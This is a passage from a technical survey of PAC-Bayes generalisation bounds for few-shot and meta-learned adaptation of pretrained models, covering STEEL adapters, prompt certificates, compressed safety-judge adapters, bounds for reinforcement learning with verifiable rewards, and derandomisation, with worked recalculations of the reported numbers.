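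In earlier methods, the centre of the prior was also the starting point for training. Zakerinia and colleagues let the two differ, which can improve accuracy. They tested this on MNIST, with 10 earlier tasks of 600 images each and new tasks of 100 images. When the digit labels were shuffled, their method had an error of 7.9%, compared with 13.7% for Amit and Meir's method and 19.6% for learning each task separately. When pixels were swapped, the learned starting point and prior were almost the same, and both their method and Amit and Meir's had an error of 9.9%.

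### Updating the hyperposterior for one task

The new examples can also change the hyperposterior. Friedman and Meir (2023), in *Adaptive Meta-Learning via Data-Dependent PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use the hyperposterior 𝒬 learned from earlier tasks as the hyperprior for one new task. The learner may then move to another distribution 𝒬′ after seeing the n new examples. For λ fixed in advance, one of their bounds on the risk for that task is

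empirical risk + [KL(𝒬′‖𝒬) + E_𝒬′ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n)

This guarantee covers a single task. The number of earlier tasks does not appear in the bound, and the failure probability is only over the draw of the new examples.

The formula is convenient but not necessary. The learner could instead average all the priors in 𝒬 into one prior and use the standard bound. The divergence from this averaged prior is never larger than the sum of the two divergences in the formula, though it may be harder to compute.

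Friedman and Meir also remove KL(Q‖P) from the bound by using a Gibbs posterior, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. The argument extends the one for differentially private priors. With 30 examples, λ = √30, δ = 0.05, no mistakes and an unchanged hyperposterior, their theorem gives a certificate of 0.31, however far Q is from P. The ordinary kl form gives a lower value at any distance up to 5.6 nats, and a Gibbs posterior with this λ is never more than 5.5 nats from its prior, so the new theorem can only help with larger samples. A simpler version in the same paper has constants that add up to 1.46 for 30 examples and fall below 1 only at 64 examples.

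### With only a few earlier tasks

The average guarantee is of little use with few earlier tasks. In Amit and Meir's theorem, the environment-level term exceeds 1 for three or fewer tasks, even if every divergence is zero and each task has unlimited data.

A better proof could not lower the bound much. Suppose the adapted classifier is always wrong in some reserves and always right in the others. Each reserve then provides only as much information as one test photograph, so the limit for a clean test set applies. After perfect results in N reserves, any guarantee that allows for such environments must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/N) at δ = 0.05, which is 0.78 for two reserves, 0.45 for five and 0.14 for 20.

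Priors learned from only a few tasks can also increase the error on a new task. In Amit and Meir's experiment with shuffled digit labels, training from scratch gave an error of 2.3%. A prior learned from one or two earlier tasks led to a higher error, and the learner needed at least three to improve on the baseline. With swapped pixels, the learner needed more earlier tasks when the tasks differed more.

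The guarantee for the new task holds even if the prior comes from a single earlier reserve, though a poor prior will raise the certificate. The survey can limit this increase by mixing the learned prior equally with a generic one before drawing the new photographs. Compared with using the better of the two priors, the mixture adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the bound's KL term. With 30 photographs and no mistakes, this raises a certificate of 0.19 to no more than 0.21.

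### A new task unlike the earlier ones

Suppose all 20 earlier reserves were forests and the next one is a desert. The average guarantee does not cover the desert because it was not drawn from the same environment. As with the move from summer to winter photographs, the change would not show up in the calculation. Adding a thousand more forests would lower the bound, but it still would not apply to the desert.

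A less obvious mismatch arises if the survey started with the reserves that were easiest to reach. Those reserves are not random draws from all its reserves, even if they are all forests. Theorists have extended the two-level bounds to tasks that depend on one another and to environments that change in a consistent way, but these extensions replace one assumption about future tasks with another. Ding and colleagues allow for a change in sample size but name a change in the type of data as a major limitation of their work.

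The single-task guarantee still holds in the desert, provided the 30 photographs are a random sample of those the classifier will face there. If the posterior stays at the forest prior and misclassifies 12 of them, the kl form gives an error bound of 0.69. If it moves 20 nats from the prior to remove every mistake, the bound is 0.57. Neither bound is tight enough to be much use. The survey would need a prior suited to deserts or more labelled photographs to get a tighter one.

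## Guarantees computed for pretrained models adapted with little data

When a pretrained model has millions of adjustable weights, a Gaussian posterior soon moves too far from the prior for 80 or even 800 examples to give a useful bound. Researchers have therefore limited the learner to a countable list of possible adaptations and given each adaptation h a prior probability P(h). As in the Occam bound, the posterior can then put all its weight on one adaptation, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1/P(h)) and a certificate for the single model that the user will deploy.

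The approach grew out of work on much larger samples. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples. Sanae Lotfi and others obtained tighter bounds in 2022 by compressing the trained network and measuring its complexity by the length of the compressed file. In 2024 they applied this method to language models, using an adapter confined to a small random subspace of its parameters. A second paper that year counted tokens instead of documents as data points. As Lamb and colleagues note, these bounds limit a model's own error in predicting the next token.

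### Choosing from a list of adapters

Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, wanted certificates for far smaller samples. They put the point at which the 2024 method becomes useful at roughly 10,000 examples. Their own method, STEEL (Sample ThEn Evaluate Learner), does not adjust any weights to the new task:

1. Train a small adapter by gradient descent for each of many earlier tasks (10,000 for each image dataset).
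2. Train a diffusion model, the kind of generator often used for images, to produce new adapters that resemble these.
3. Draw 20,000 candidate adapters from the generator and fix the list.
4. When the new task arrives, run every candidate on the support set and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single candidate fixed in advance, the probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With M candidates, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most M e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, for every candidate on the list,

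R(h) ≤ r(h) + √[ ln(M/δ) / (2n) ]

This is the square-root version of the Occam bound with equal prior probabilities, so the KL divergence is ln M. The complexity term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the fewest mistakes also has the smallest bound.

Sixteen labelled images from each of five classes make 80 examples. With 20,000 candidates, the KL divergence is 9.9 nats. At δ = 0.05, the complexity term is √(12.9/160), or 0.284, and a hundred times as many candidates would raise it only to 0.33. With 20,000 candidates, the term is 0.57 for four images per class and 1.14 for one. These values agree with the experiments, where the median certificate first fell below the chance-level error of 0.8 at four images per class.

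A longer list can contain a better adapter, but it increases the complexity term. With 80 examples, going from 1,000 to 20,000 candidates adds 0.035 to that term, so the bound improves only if the longer list contains an adapter that makes about three fewer mistakes on those examples. In the paper's examples, the bound for a flower task kept improving as the list grew, while the bound for a texture task was best after relatively few candidates.

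### What STEEL achieved on images

The pretrained model was CLIP, and each adapter was a prompt of two artificial tokens (1,024 numbers in total) placed before the name of each class. The new tasks contained no classes from the earlier ones. With 16 images per class, STEEL's certificate was below 0.8 on every task for birds, textures and flowers, and on 97.5% of tasks for aircraft.

For adapters trained by gradient descent, Rezk and colleagues used a code-length bound and assumed one bit for each of the 1,024 parameters. All the certificates were 2.55 or more. They counted each bit as one nat, but even with the correct conversion the complexity term is 2.1. The certificates are this large because of the number of adjustable parameters, not because of gradient descent.

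They also compared STEEL with Meta-PB, their less compute-intensive variant of Zakerinia and colleagues' method, which learns a Gaussian prior from earlier tasks. Meta-PB's median bound ranged from 0.55 for birds to 1.25 for aircraft. These numbers are not valid certificates, because Meta-PB applied the bound to unclipped cross-entropy. Its formula would also add 0.26 even if the posterior equaled the prior, which is almost as much as STEEL's whole complexity term.

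STEEL's certificates come with some loss of accuracy. With 16 images per class, it classified 79.0% of test images correctly on average, compared with 84.9% for gradient training. With one image per class, STEEL was slightly ahead, at 73.2% against 72.1%. Gradient training gains more from additional examples because it can keep adjusting the adapter, while STEEL can only choose again from the same list.

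The reported accuracies also show what a user could achieve by training with gradient descent on eight images per class and testing on the other eight. The table's third column of numbers gives the average test error of gradient training with eight images per class. The fourth gives the exact test-set bound if the classifier makes mistakes at that rate on the 40 held-out images.

| Images | STEEL, test error | STEEL, median certificate | Half held out, test error | Half held out, certificate |
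|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.116 | 0.36 | 0.103 | 0.21 |
| Textures | 0.185 | 0.42 | 0.149 | 0.27 |
| Aircraft | 0.386 | 0.61 | 0.379 | 0.52 |
| Flowers | 0.151 | 0.40 | 0.057 | 0.15 |

Holding out half the images gives a more accurate classifier and a lower certificate on all four datasets. Using the kl version of STEEL's bound would lower its certificates, but only to about 0.31, 0.40, 0.61 and 0.36.

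Even without adaptation, CLIP has guarantees competitive with STEEL's. Rezk and colleagues report test-set bounds for unadapted CLIP of 0.30 for birds, 0.53 for textures, 0.71 for aircraft and 0.43 for flowers. They conclude that STEEL's guarantees are tighter, but this is not true for birds. The exact test-set bound, applied to CLIP's average error rates, gives lower values of about 0.25, 0.42, 0.62 and 0.27. Compared with these values, STEEL's guarantees have no clear advantage on any of the four datasets, although its classifiers make fewer mistakes than unadapted CLIP.

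STEEL's certificates become tighter with larger support sets. In another experiment, the generator was trained on one collection of bird photographs and the new tasks came from another. With 128 images per class, the gap between certificate and test error fell to 6%. The bound remained valid despite the change of collection.

### Personalised language models

Rezk and colleagues also tested STEEL on LaMP, a benchmark for personalising language models in which each user is a separate task. They adapted Flan-T5, a small language model, by choosing from 10,000 candidate adapters with 2,592 parameters each. Running every candidate would have taken too long, so they grouped similar adapters and searched only the most promising group. This search can miss the best adapter, but the bound still holds.

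STEEL gave non-vacuous certificates to 65% of users for tagging films, 15% for predicting product ratings and 99% for writing titles of scholarly papers. Gradient training gave none. The threshold for "non-vacuous" seems to differ between tasks. For product ratings it must have been well below 1, because the median certificate was 0.93 and only 15% counted as non-vacuous.

Personalising with STEEL involved almost no loss of performance compared with gradient training. STEEL tagged 63.7% of films correctly, against 63.3% for gradient training, though its average error in predicting ratings was slightly larger (0.231 against 0.217). However, the median certificate for tagging films was 0.80, more than twice the actual error rate. The search was also slow, taking 1,200 GPU hours for the titles.

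### Choosing a prompt

Written prompts also form a countable set. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, credit Akinwande and others (2023) with the first non-vacuous bounds for prompts. Akinwande's group searched for CLIP prompts one token at a time and used a language model's likelihood as the prior. With large datasets, such as about 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

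A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the prior probability of the prompt. The KL divergence is therefore the sum of −ln(probability) over the tokens. Five tokens with a probability of 1/30 each contribute 17 nats. The product must also include the probability that the prompt ends after its last token. Otherwise, the probabilities of all possible prompts would add up to more than 1 and would not form a proper prior.

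Madras and colleagues made the prior more informative by giving the language model some text before it scored each prompt. They wanted prompts that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in online comments. For the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", the KL divergence fell from 39.6 nats without any preceding text to 26.9 nats when the model was first given a short note that the task was to detect hate speech.

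They then searched for prompts automatically. A search for accuracy alone found a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics, with a divergence of 83.3 nats. A search for the smallest bound found "Is this hate speech?", with a divergence of 17.4 nats. The long prompt had a lower error rate on the sample (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher one on the test set (14.1% against 11.2%). The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the bound helped prevent overfitting.

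### Recomputing the prompt certificate

The reported certificate for "Is this hate speech?" is 0.468, with 160 examples and δ = 0.1. The formula given for it is

R ≤ r + √(2rc) + 2c, where c = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

c is (17.4 + 5.5)/160, or 0.143. With r = 0.131, the formula gives 0.131 + 0.194 + 0.287, which is 0.61. Replacing the last term, 2c, with c gives exactly the reported 0.468, and the same change reproduces the other certificates that Madras and colleagues calculated for 160 examples.

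This mismatch does not make the certificate too low, because the formula with c in place of 2c is the valid bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. Solving the kl form directly gives an even lower value of 0.37.

Another problem is that the search tested promising prompts on more examples, so n depended on the results. A version of the kl form that holds simultaneously for every sample size would account for this and be only slightly looser, provided that the search tested each prompt on the examples in random order.

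For one prior, Madras and colleagues optimised the introductory text to make several successful prompts likely, and those prompts came from an earlier search on the same task. They do not say that the earlier search used separate data. If it used the same comments, the prior depended on the sample, and its bound of 0.587 with 160 examples is unproven. This does not affect the best certificate, which used the note written by hand.

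If whoever wrote the handwritten prompt did not consult the sample, the prompt is a fixed predictor and needs no prior. Its reported bound corresponds to a test on 40 comments with seven mistakes. The exact test-set bound is then 0.28 at the same confidence level, well below the 0.37 that the kl form gives for the optimised prompt with 160 comments. The optimised prompt may still be the better classifier, but the sample does not establish that.

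### Choosing a short description

Lamb and colleagues, whose prior favours adapters with short descriptions, started from five existing language models that judge safety and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each model to four sets of labelled examples.

The file that describes the adapter must use a code in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If a fair coin is tossed to produce bits until they form a complete description, a particular description of L bits appears with probability 2^(−L). Only one description can be completed first, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality) and can serve as a prior. The KL divergence for a description of L bits is then at most L ln 2, and each bit raises this limit by about 0.69 nats.

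Anyone who knows the code can rebuild the adapter from the file. The code, the pretrained judge and the method of unpacking the file must be fixed before the sample arrives. Anything the learner chose by looking at the sample must either go into the file or count as a choice among several priors.

Lamb and colleagues used TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA, to get short descriptions. Ordinary LoRA learns two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. TinyLoRA fixes the possible directions of change in advance, using the pretrained weights and random matrices, and learns only how far to move in each direction. In the smallest version, all the weight matrices in a layer share one learned number.

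Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the judges, has 32 layers, so this adapter has 32 learned numbers. They are trained by ordinary gradient descent, then each is set to −s, 0 or s, which takes two bits to store. Storing a separate 16-bit value of s for each layer would take 576 bits in total. LoRA-GT, the new version by Lamb and colleagues, uses the same s for all layers and needs 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

Including the 11 bits that record the file's length, the KL divergence is at most 63.1 nats. The smallest dataset, Egida, has 792 examples. The version of Catoni's bound used here has a logarithmic term of ln[(2 + √(2 × 792))/0.05], which is 6.7. Adding this to the 63.1 nats and dividing by 792 gives 0.088.

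If the judge made no mistakes on the sample, its certificate would be 1 − e^(−0.088), or 0.084. If it misclassified 15% of the sample, the certificate would be the largest R for which kl(0.15, R) ≤ 0.088, which is 0.335. With the same error rate but 576 bits instead of 80, it would be 0.65. The judge's actual certificate was 0.382, because its error on the sample was probably somewhat higher than 15% and a few more bits recorded the random seed and the choice of settings.

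### Results for the safety judges

The table gives the range over the five judges for the mistake-counting loss. The last column shows the test error of standard LoRA.

| Dataset | n | LoRA-GT, certificate | LoRA-GT, test error | Standard LoRA, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
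| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

Standard LoRA was more accurate, but its certificates were all vacuous, even with the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, where its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss. Lamb and colleagues describe its loss of accuracy relative to standard LoRA as generally slight. The loss was 2 to 7 percentage points on BeaverTails, but for one judge on Aegis, test error rose from 0.118 to 0.282.

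The best number of bits per learned number depended on the sample size. Two bits gave the lowest certificates on average on the two smaller datasets. Four bits were better on the two larger ones, because a longer description added little to the bound and coarse rounding caused more mistakes.

They also certified the Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the correct answer, 0 or 1. A judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier risk of 0.25. On Egida, the certificates were between 0.307 and 0.337, which is below the maximum risk of 1 but does not guarantee that the adapted judges are better than one that always answers "50%". On BeaverTails, all the certificates were below 0.25.

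### Comparison with held-out examples

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with test-set bounds that held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When the held-out share was very small, the certificates were lower by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bounds were lower than the certificates once about 10% of the data was held out on these two datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two were always within 0.03 of each other.

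Holding out ten percent of Egida would provide only 79 test examples. A test-set bound doesn't limit the size of the adapter, so the user could switch to standard LoRA. If LoRA's error rate stayed near 10% with a tenth of the data held out, it would make about eight mistakes on those 79 examples. The exact test-set bound would then be 0.18, half the best PAC-Bayes certificate for Egida.

The full results compare adapters with one another but omit a second alternative, the judges before adaptation. A fixed judge that misclassified a third of the 792 examples would have a test-set bound of about 0.36, the same as the best LoRA-GT certificate. The certificates therefore show that the adapted judges work reasonably well, but not that adaptation improved them.

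Lamb and colleagues argue that a test-set bound does not explain why a model performs well on new data, because it depends only on the held-out errors. A PAC-Bayes certificate relates performance to the simplicity of the adaptation. For example, a judge whose adaptation is stored in an 80-bit file cannot have memorised 792 labels, because the file is far too short to hold them.

But a smaller certificate does not always mean a better model. On Egida, choosing the settings for the 1-billion-parameter judge by certificate gave a test error of 0.204 and a certificate of 0.394. Choosing them by error on held-out examples gave a lower test error, 0.168, but a larger certificate, 0.568. Averaged over the four datasets, the test errors were similar, at 0.217 when choosing by certificate and 0.209 when choosing by held-out error.

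### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Code-length priors also work for models that learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on computer code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports the first non-vacuous bounds computed for language models trained this way.

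The model samples its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The proof handles this with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to the score of every possible token and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The question, the noise and the adapter now determine the answer. Because the question and the noise do not depend on which adapter the learner chose, the usual argument for a fixed predictor applies.

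Suppose there are n training questions, g attempts at each, and an adapter described by L bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's accuracy on new questions is at least

measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√g) √[ (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ]

In the bracket's first factor, the 1 accounts for the random choice of questions and 1/√g accounts for the random attempts. With g = 64 attempts per question, the second term adds one eighth as much to the penalty as the first.

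Training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave poor results, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a much larger one, the teacher. They then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers, and rounded the student's parameters to five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher may use the same questions without increasing the penalty. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and skipping the imitation step lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

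The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the four subjects were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Unlike the results for the safety judges, the guarantee therefore shows that training improved the model on new questions from the same source.

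These samples are large, with 438,908 to 2,544,390 training questions. In the first three subjects, the penalty for the choice of questions was 7 to 8 points, which implies a KL divergence of very roughly 4,000 to 6,500 nats. That is about a hundredth of a nat per question, far too little for the student to have memorised the answers. With only a few hundred questions, the same adapter would have no useful guarantee.

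Holding out questions would again give a tighter bound. To save time, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training questions, which were at most 1% of the data. If Zhu and colleagues had kept them out of training, the test-set bound would have been about 2 points below the measured accuracy. The bound would also have worked for the more accurate teacher.

### The methods side by side

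The table uses the mistake-counting loss. For the safety judge, it shows the adapted Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Method | n | Source of the prior | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEL, four image datasets | 80 | Adapters generated from earlier tasks | 9.9 | 0.36–0.61 (medians) | 0.12–0.39 |
| Prompt for hate speech | 160 | Language-model likelihood after a short note | 17.4 | 0.468 reported; 0.37 with the kl form | 0.112 |
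| Safety judge, Egida | 792 | Length of the adapter's description | Slightly above 63 | 0.382 | 0.143 |
| Safety judge, BeaverTails | 300,567 | Length of the adapter's description | About 380 | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning | 438,908–2,544,390 | Length of the adapter's description | About 4,000–6,500 in three subjects | 6–11 points above the measured error | Varies by subject |

The prompt certificate holds with 90% confidence and the others with 95%, and the rows concern different tasks, so the table does not show which method is best. With 792 examples, a guarantee can still be useful at a divergence of 63 nats. The methods for 80 and 160 examples kept the divergence below 20 nats.

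Most of the benchmarks were public before the models were trained, so the pretraining data may have included some of the examples, which would undermine the certificates. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap for their judges.

Suppose the wildlife survey has 30 photographs, sets δ = 0.05, and chooses a classifier that labels every photograph correctly. If it picked that classifier from the 20 it already has from other reserves, the Occam bound would give a certificate of 0.18. The certificate would be higher for the other choices: 0.35 for one of 20,000 generated adapters, 0.49 for a prompt with a divergence of 17.4 nats, and 0.89 for an 80-bit adapter.

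## Penalties taken from the bound without its guarantee

Many methods train with the penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound, or cite the bound to justify their design, without computing a certificate. They may still work well, but the evidence for that is experimental, because the theorem does not cover the model people end up using.

Some of these methods stay close to the theory. *PAC-DP* (2026) trains a robot controller on an objective derived from the kl form and draws the network's weights from a Gaussian posterior during training. Others use the bound only to support their reasoning. Verma and colleagues have a bound for weighted training conversations that includes an effective sample size, but their training objective includes neither that quantity nor the KL divergence. They learn the weights from the model's results on validation tasks. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial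 Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) use the bound to interpret a comparison of forecasting models. They call this interpretation heuristic because a single unadapted model can have infinite divergence from the prior.

### The Meta-LoRA objective

Wang and colleagues' system for personalising language models, which uses the 1/n penalty mentioned earlier, shows in detail what such a method keeps from the theorem and what it gives up. It adapts LLaMA-3-8B to one user's conversations in a new subject area, such as food or finance, usually from five examples.

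The system first practises on ten other subject areas. It adapts a LoRA adapter to a few examples from one user, tests it on other examples from the same user, and changes the starting weights so that the adapted version does better. The resulting weights θ₀ are both the starting point for the new area and the centre of the prior. In the new area, the adapter takes five gradient steps to reduce

L(θ) + [(1 + αH)/n] × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)

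where the sum runs over the adapter's weights.

- L is the average loss on the n examples.
- σᵢ² is the prior variance of weight i. The system learns one variance for each of three groups of layers during practice.
- H measures how uncertain the starting model is about the user's example responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues set α to 1, so uncertainty can at most double the penalty.
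- Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss for weight i, which roughly measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. It approximates a quantity called the Fisher information.

With H = 0 and every Fᵢ = 1, the penalty is KL(Q‖P)/n for two Gaussians with the same variances. The prior is valid because θ₀ and the variances do not depend on the new examples. But F and H depend on those examples, so a prior that included F would break the independence rule.

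The training loss also differs from the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues train on L, the negative log-likelihood per token, which has no upper limit. For the theorem, they convert it to 1 − e^(−loss/5), which lies between 0 and 1. Finally, the system answers users with the weights at the centre of Q, while the bound covers weights drawn at random from Q. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these differences and claim no guarantee for the deployed model.

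Models drawn at random from Q would behave very differently from the model at its centre. The prior variances start between 0.05 and 0.15. The adapter adds twice the product of LoRA's two thin matrices to each weight matrix. If every entry of those thin matrices has a variance of 0.05, the noise in each weight of the full matrix has a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Weights in such models are typically a few hundredths in size, so a model drawn from Q would probably produce gibberish. Training can reduce the variances to as little as 0.001, but moving the adapter then adds far more to the KL divergence.

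Five examples would be too few in any case, because the paper's version of the square-root bound is at least 0.69 at δ = 0.05. On the converted scale, this is the loss of a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.3%. The bound becomes vacuous when the KL divergence reaches 5.2 nats, and moving each of the adapter's roughly 6.8 million weights by 0.001 adds 13.6 nats even at the largest variance the method allows.

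### What the experiments support

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the win rate, averaged over five new subject areas. The win rate is the percentage of the system's responses that an automatic judge preferred to a reference response.

| Variant | No examples | Five examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.5 | 73.2 | 13.7 |
| Constant in place of 1/n | 55.9 | 69.6 | 13.7 |
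| No uncertainty term H | 57.6 | 70.8 | 13.2 |
| One variance for all layers | 59.3 | 71.7 | 12.4 |
| No Fisher weights F | 58.2 | 72.2 | 14.0 |
| Plain Meta-LoRA, no penalty | 59.2 | 68.4 | 9.2 |
| No weight updates | 59.0 | 63.4 | 4.4 |

With five examples, the full method beats plain Meta-LoRA by 4.8 points. The standard deviations over ten runs are 1.3 and 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs. The penalty adds only 0.22 seconds to a response that otherwise takes 3.20 seconds.

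Replacing the penalty's 1/n scaling with a constant lowers the win rate by 3.6 points both with five examples and with none, when there is no update for the penalty to affect. Wang and colleagues explain that they retrained every variant from scratch, so changing the penalty also changes the starting point, θ₀. The 1/n scaling therefore seems to have helped by producing a better starting point rather than by making the five examples more useful.

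A comparison at a single sample size can't test the scaling, because a constant of 1/5 gives the same penalty when n = 5. Testing it would require comparing the two rules at several values of n. Wang and colleagues did vary n for the full method, which reached a win rate of 66.9 with one example and, with three, about 90% of its win rate with ten. It beat ordinary fine-tuning and MAML at every size from 0 to 10. These results show that the system learns quickly, but the comparison did not include the version with a constant. They also report a win rate of 54.7 without examples, which conflicts with the 59.5 in the table.

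The penalty may not have restrained the updates much. If the variances stayed near their starting values and the loss gradient stayed the same for all five steps, the penalty without Fisher weights would shorten the total move by at most 8% at the learning rate of 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used in new areas. The Fisher weights would weaken it further wherever the average squared gradient is below 1. Either training made the variances much smaller, or most of the 4.8 points came from something else, possibly the learning rate. The paper lists a rate of 0.0001 for plain Meta-LoRA's steps, and if that rate also applied in the new areas, plain Meta-LoRA may have moved too little.

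Even if the penalty did restrain the updates, the experiments would not show that it worked because of PAC-Bayes. They lack the obvious control, a simple fixed-strength penalty for moving away from θ₀, with no Fisher weights, uncertainty term or separate variances. The 1/n scaling also follows from Bayes' rule. With a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀, the most probable weights after n examples minimise the average log loss plus Σ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²n). Apart from averaging over tokens, this is the same objective without F and H.

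The theory also doesn't specify which layers should have large variances, and this choice had a bigger effect than any part of the penalty. On validation tasks, starting variances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.08 for the early, middle and late layers gave a win rate of 72.9, while 0.15, 0.05 and 0.12 gave 62.3.

### What it costs to certify a single predictor

Derandomisation turns a guarantee for the randomised predictor into one for a single predictor. For continuous losses, *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (2019) uses the distance between predictors to limit how much this weakens the guarantee.

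Sometimes derandomisation does not weaken the guarantee. If the loss is convex in the weights, as squared error is for linear regression, Jensen's inequality implies that the centre's risk is at most R(Q). For a linear binary classifier with a Gaussian posterior, at least half of the random draws misclassify any example that the centre misclassifies, so the centre's risk is at most 2R(Q). A certificate of 0.49 for R(Q) would then become 0.98 for the centre.

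Neural networks generally allow neither shortcut. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give the exact extra term for the predictor h̄ at the centre of Q:

[R(h̄) − R(Q)] − [r(h̄) − r(Q)]

The learner can compute the second bracket but not the first. To bound the whole term, Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that the loss changes smoothly with the network's output, so the loss cannot be a count of mistakes. Their bound on the term shrinks as 1/√n but is large for small samples. If the loss at the centre can differ from the average loss over draws by up to 0.1, and δ = 0.05, one part of their bound for unbounded losses adds 0.47 for 30 examples and 1.14 for five.

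Another approach is to draw one predictor from Q, keep it, and certify that one. Researchers call the resulting bounds disintegrated. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) restates a general theorem of this kind by Omar Rivasplata and others. In its kl form, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h,

kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

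The log ratio replaces the KL divergence, which is the log ratio's average over draws. The bound is therefore no looser on average, but it varies with the draw. If the survey's prior and posterior are Gaussians of equal width with a KL divergence of 5 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats. For a drawn classifier that makes three mistakes on 30 photographs, the certificate would lie between 0.41 and 0.55 in about two thirds of draws. The survey is not allowed to keep drawing classifiers until it gets one with a low certificate.

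In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) use a Rényi divergence, which does not depend on the draw and is easier to minimise in training. In the version they recommend, this adds ln(8/δ²), or 8.1 nats, to the numerator. Divided by n, that is 0.002 for 5,000 examples, 0.27 for 30 and 1.6 for five. For Gaussians of equal width, this Rényi divergence is twice the KL divergence. Together, the added term and the doubled divergence would raise the survey's certificate from 0.49 to 0.70. Disintegrated bounds apply to a random draw, so they still would not cover the centre that Meta-LoRA deploys.

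Narrowing Q until its draws behave like its centre does not solve the problem, because the KL term grows too large. Under the formula in *FragileFlow* (2026) for LoRA adapters, cutting the variance of 6.8 million weights by just 10% would add about 18,000 nats to that term.

*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) instead uses the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others. When the centre has a large margin, noise in the weights rarely changes the prediction. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that this method leaves an error term that does not shrink as n grows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that margin-based bounds for single predictors cannot be tighter than a uniform convergence bound, which has to hold at once for all the predictors the algorithm is likely to produce. Such worst-case bounds are often vacuous for neural networks.

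### Two different KL penalties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that score highly under a reward model fitted to people's preferences. It usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. This penalty compares the probabilities that the two models assign to responses to the same prompt, whereas the PAC-Bayes penalty KL(Q‖P) compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to settings of the weights.

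Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use both. Their training objective is the average of

reward − β × ln(model's probability of the response / reference model's probability)

The average of the logarithm is the output KL divergence, and its weight β does not depend on the number of prompts. Their theorem bounds the gap between the measured value of this objective and its true value. With n prompts, k responses to each and log ratios clipped at ±τ, the sampling part of the bound is

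(1 + 2βτ) × [√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ))/(2n)) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ))/(2nk))]

This part contains only the parameter KL and shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The output KL is a term in the objective, so adding prompts makes the estimate of it more accurate but does not make it smaller.

Either divergence can be large when the other is small. If a developer saves 20 versions of a model, then draws new prompts and picks the version that does best on them, the parameter KL with a uniform prior is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, even if the chosen version's responses are nothing like the reference model's. Conversely, rescaling a network's weights can add many nats to the parameter KL without changing any response.

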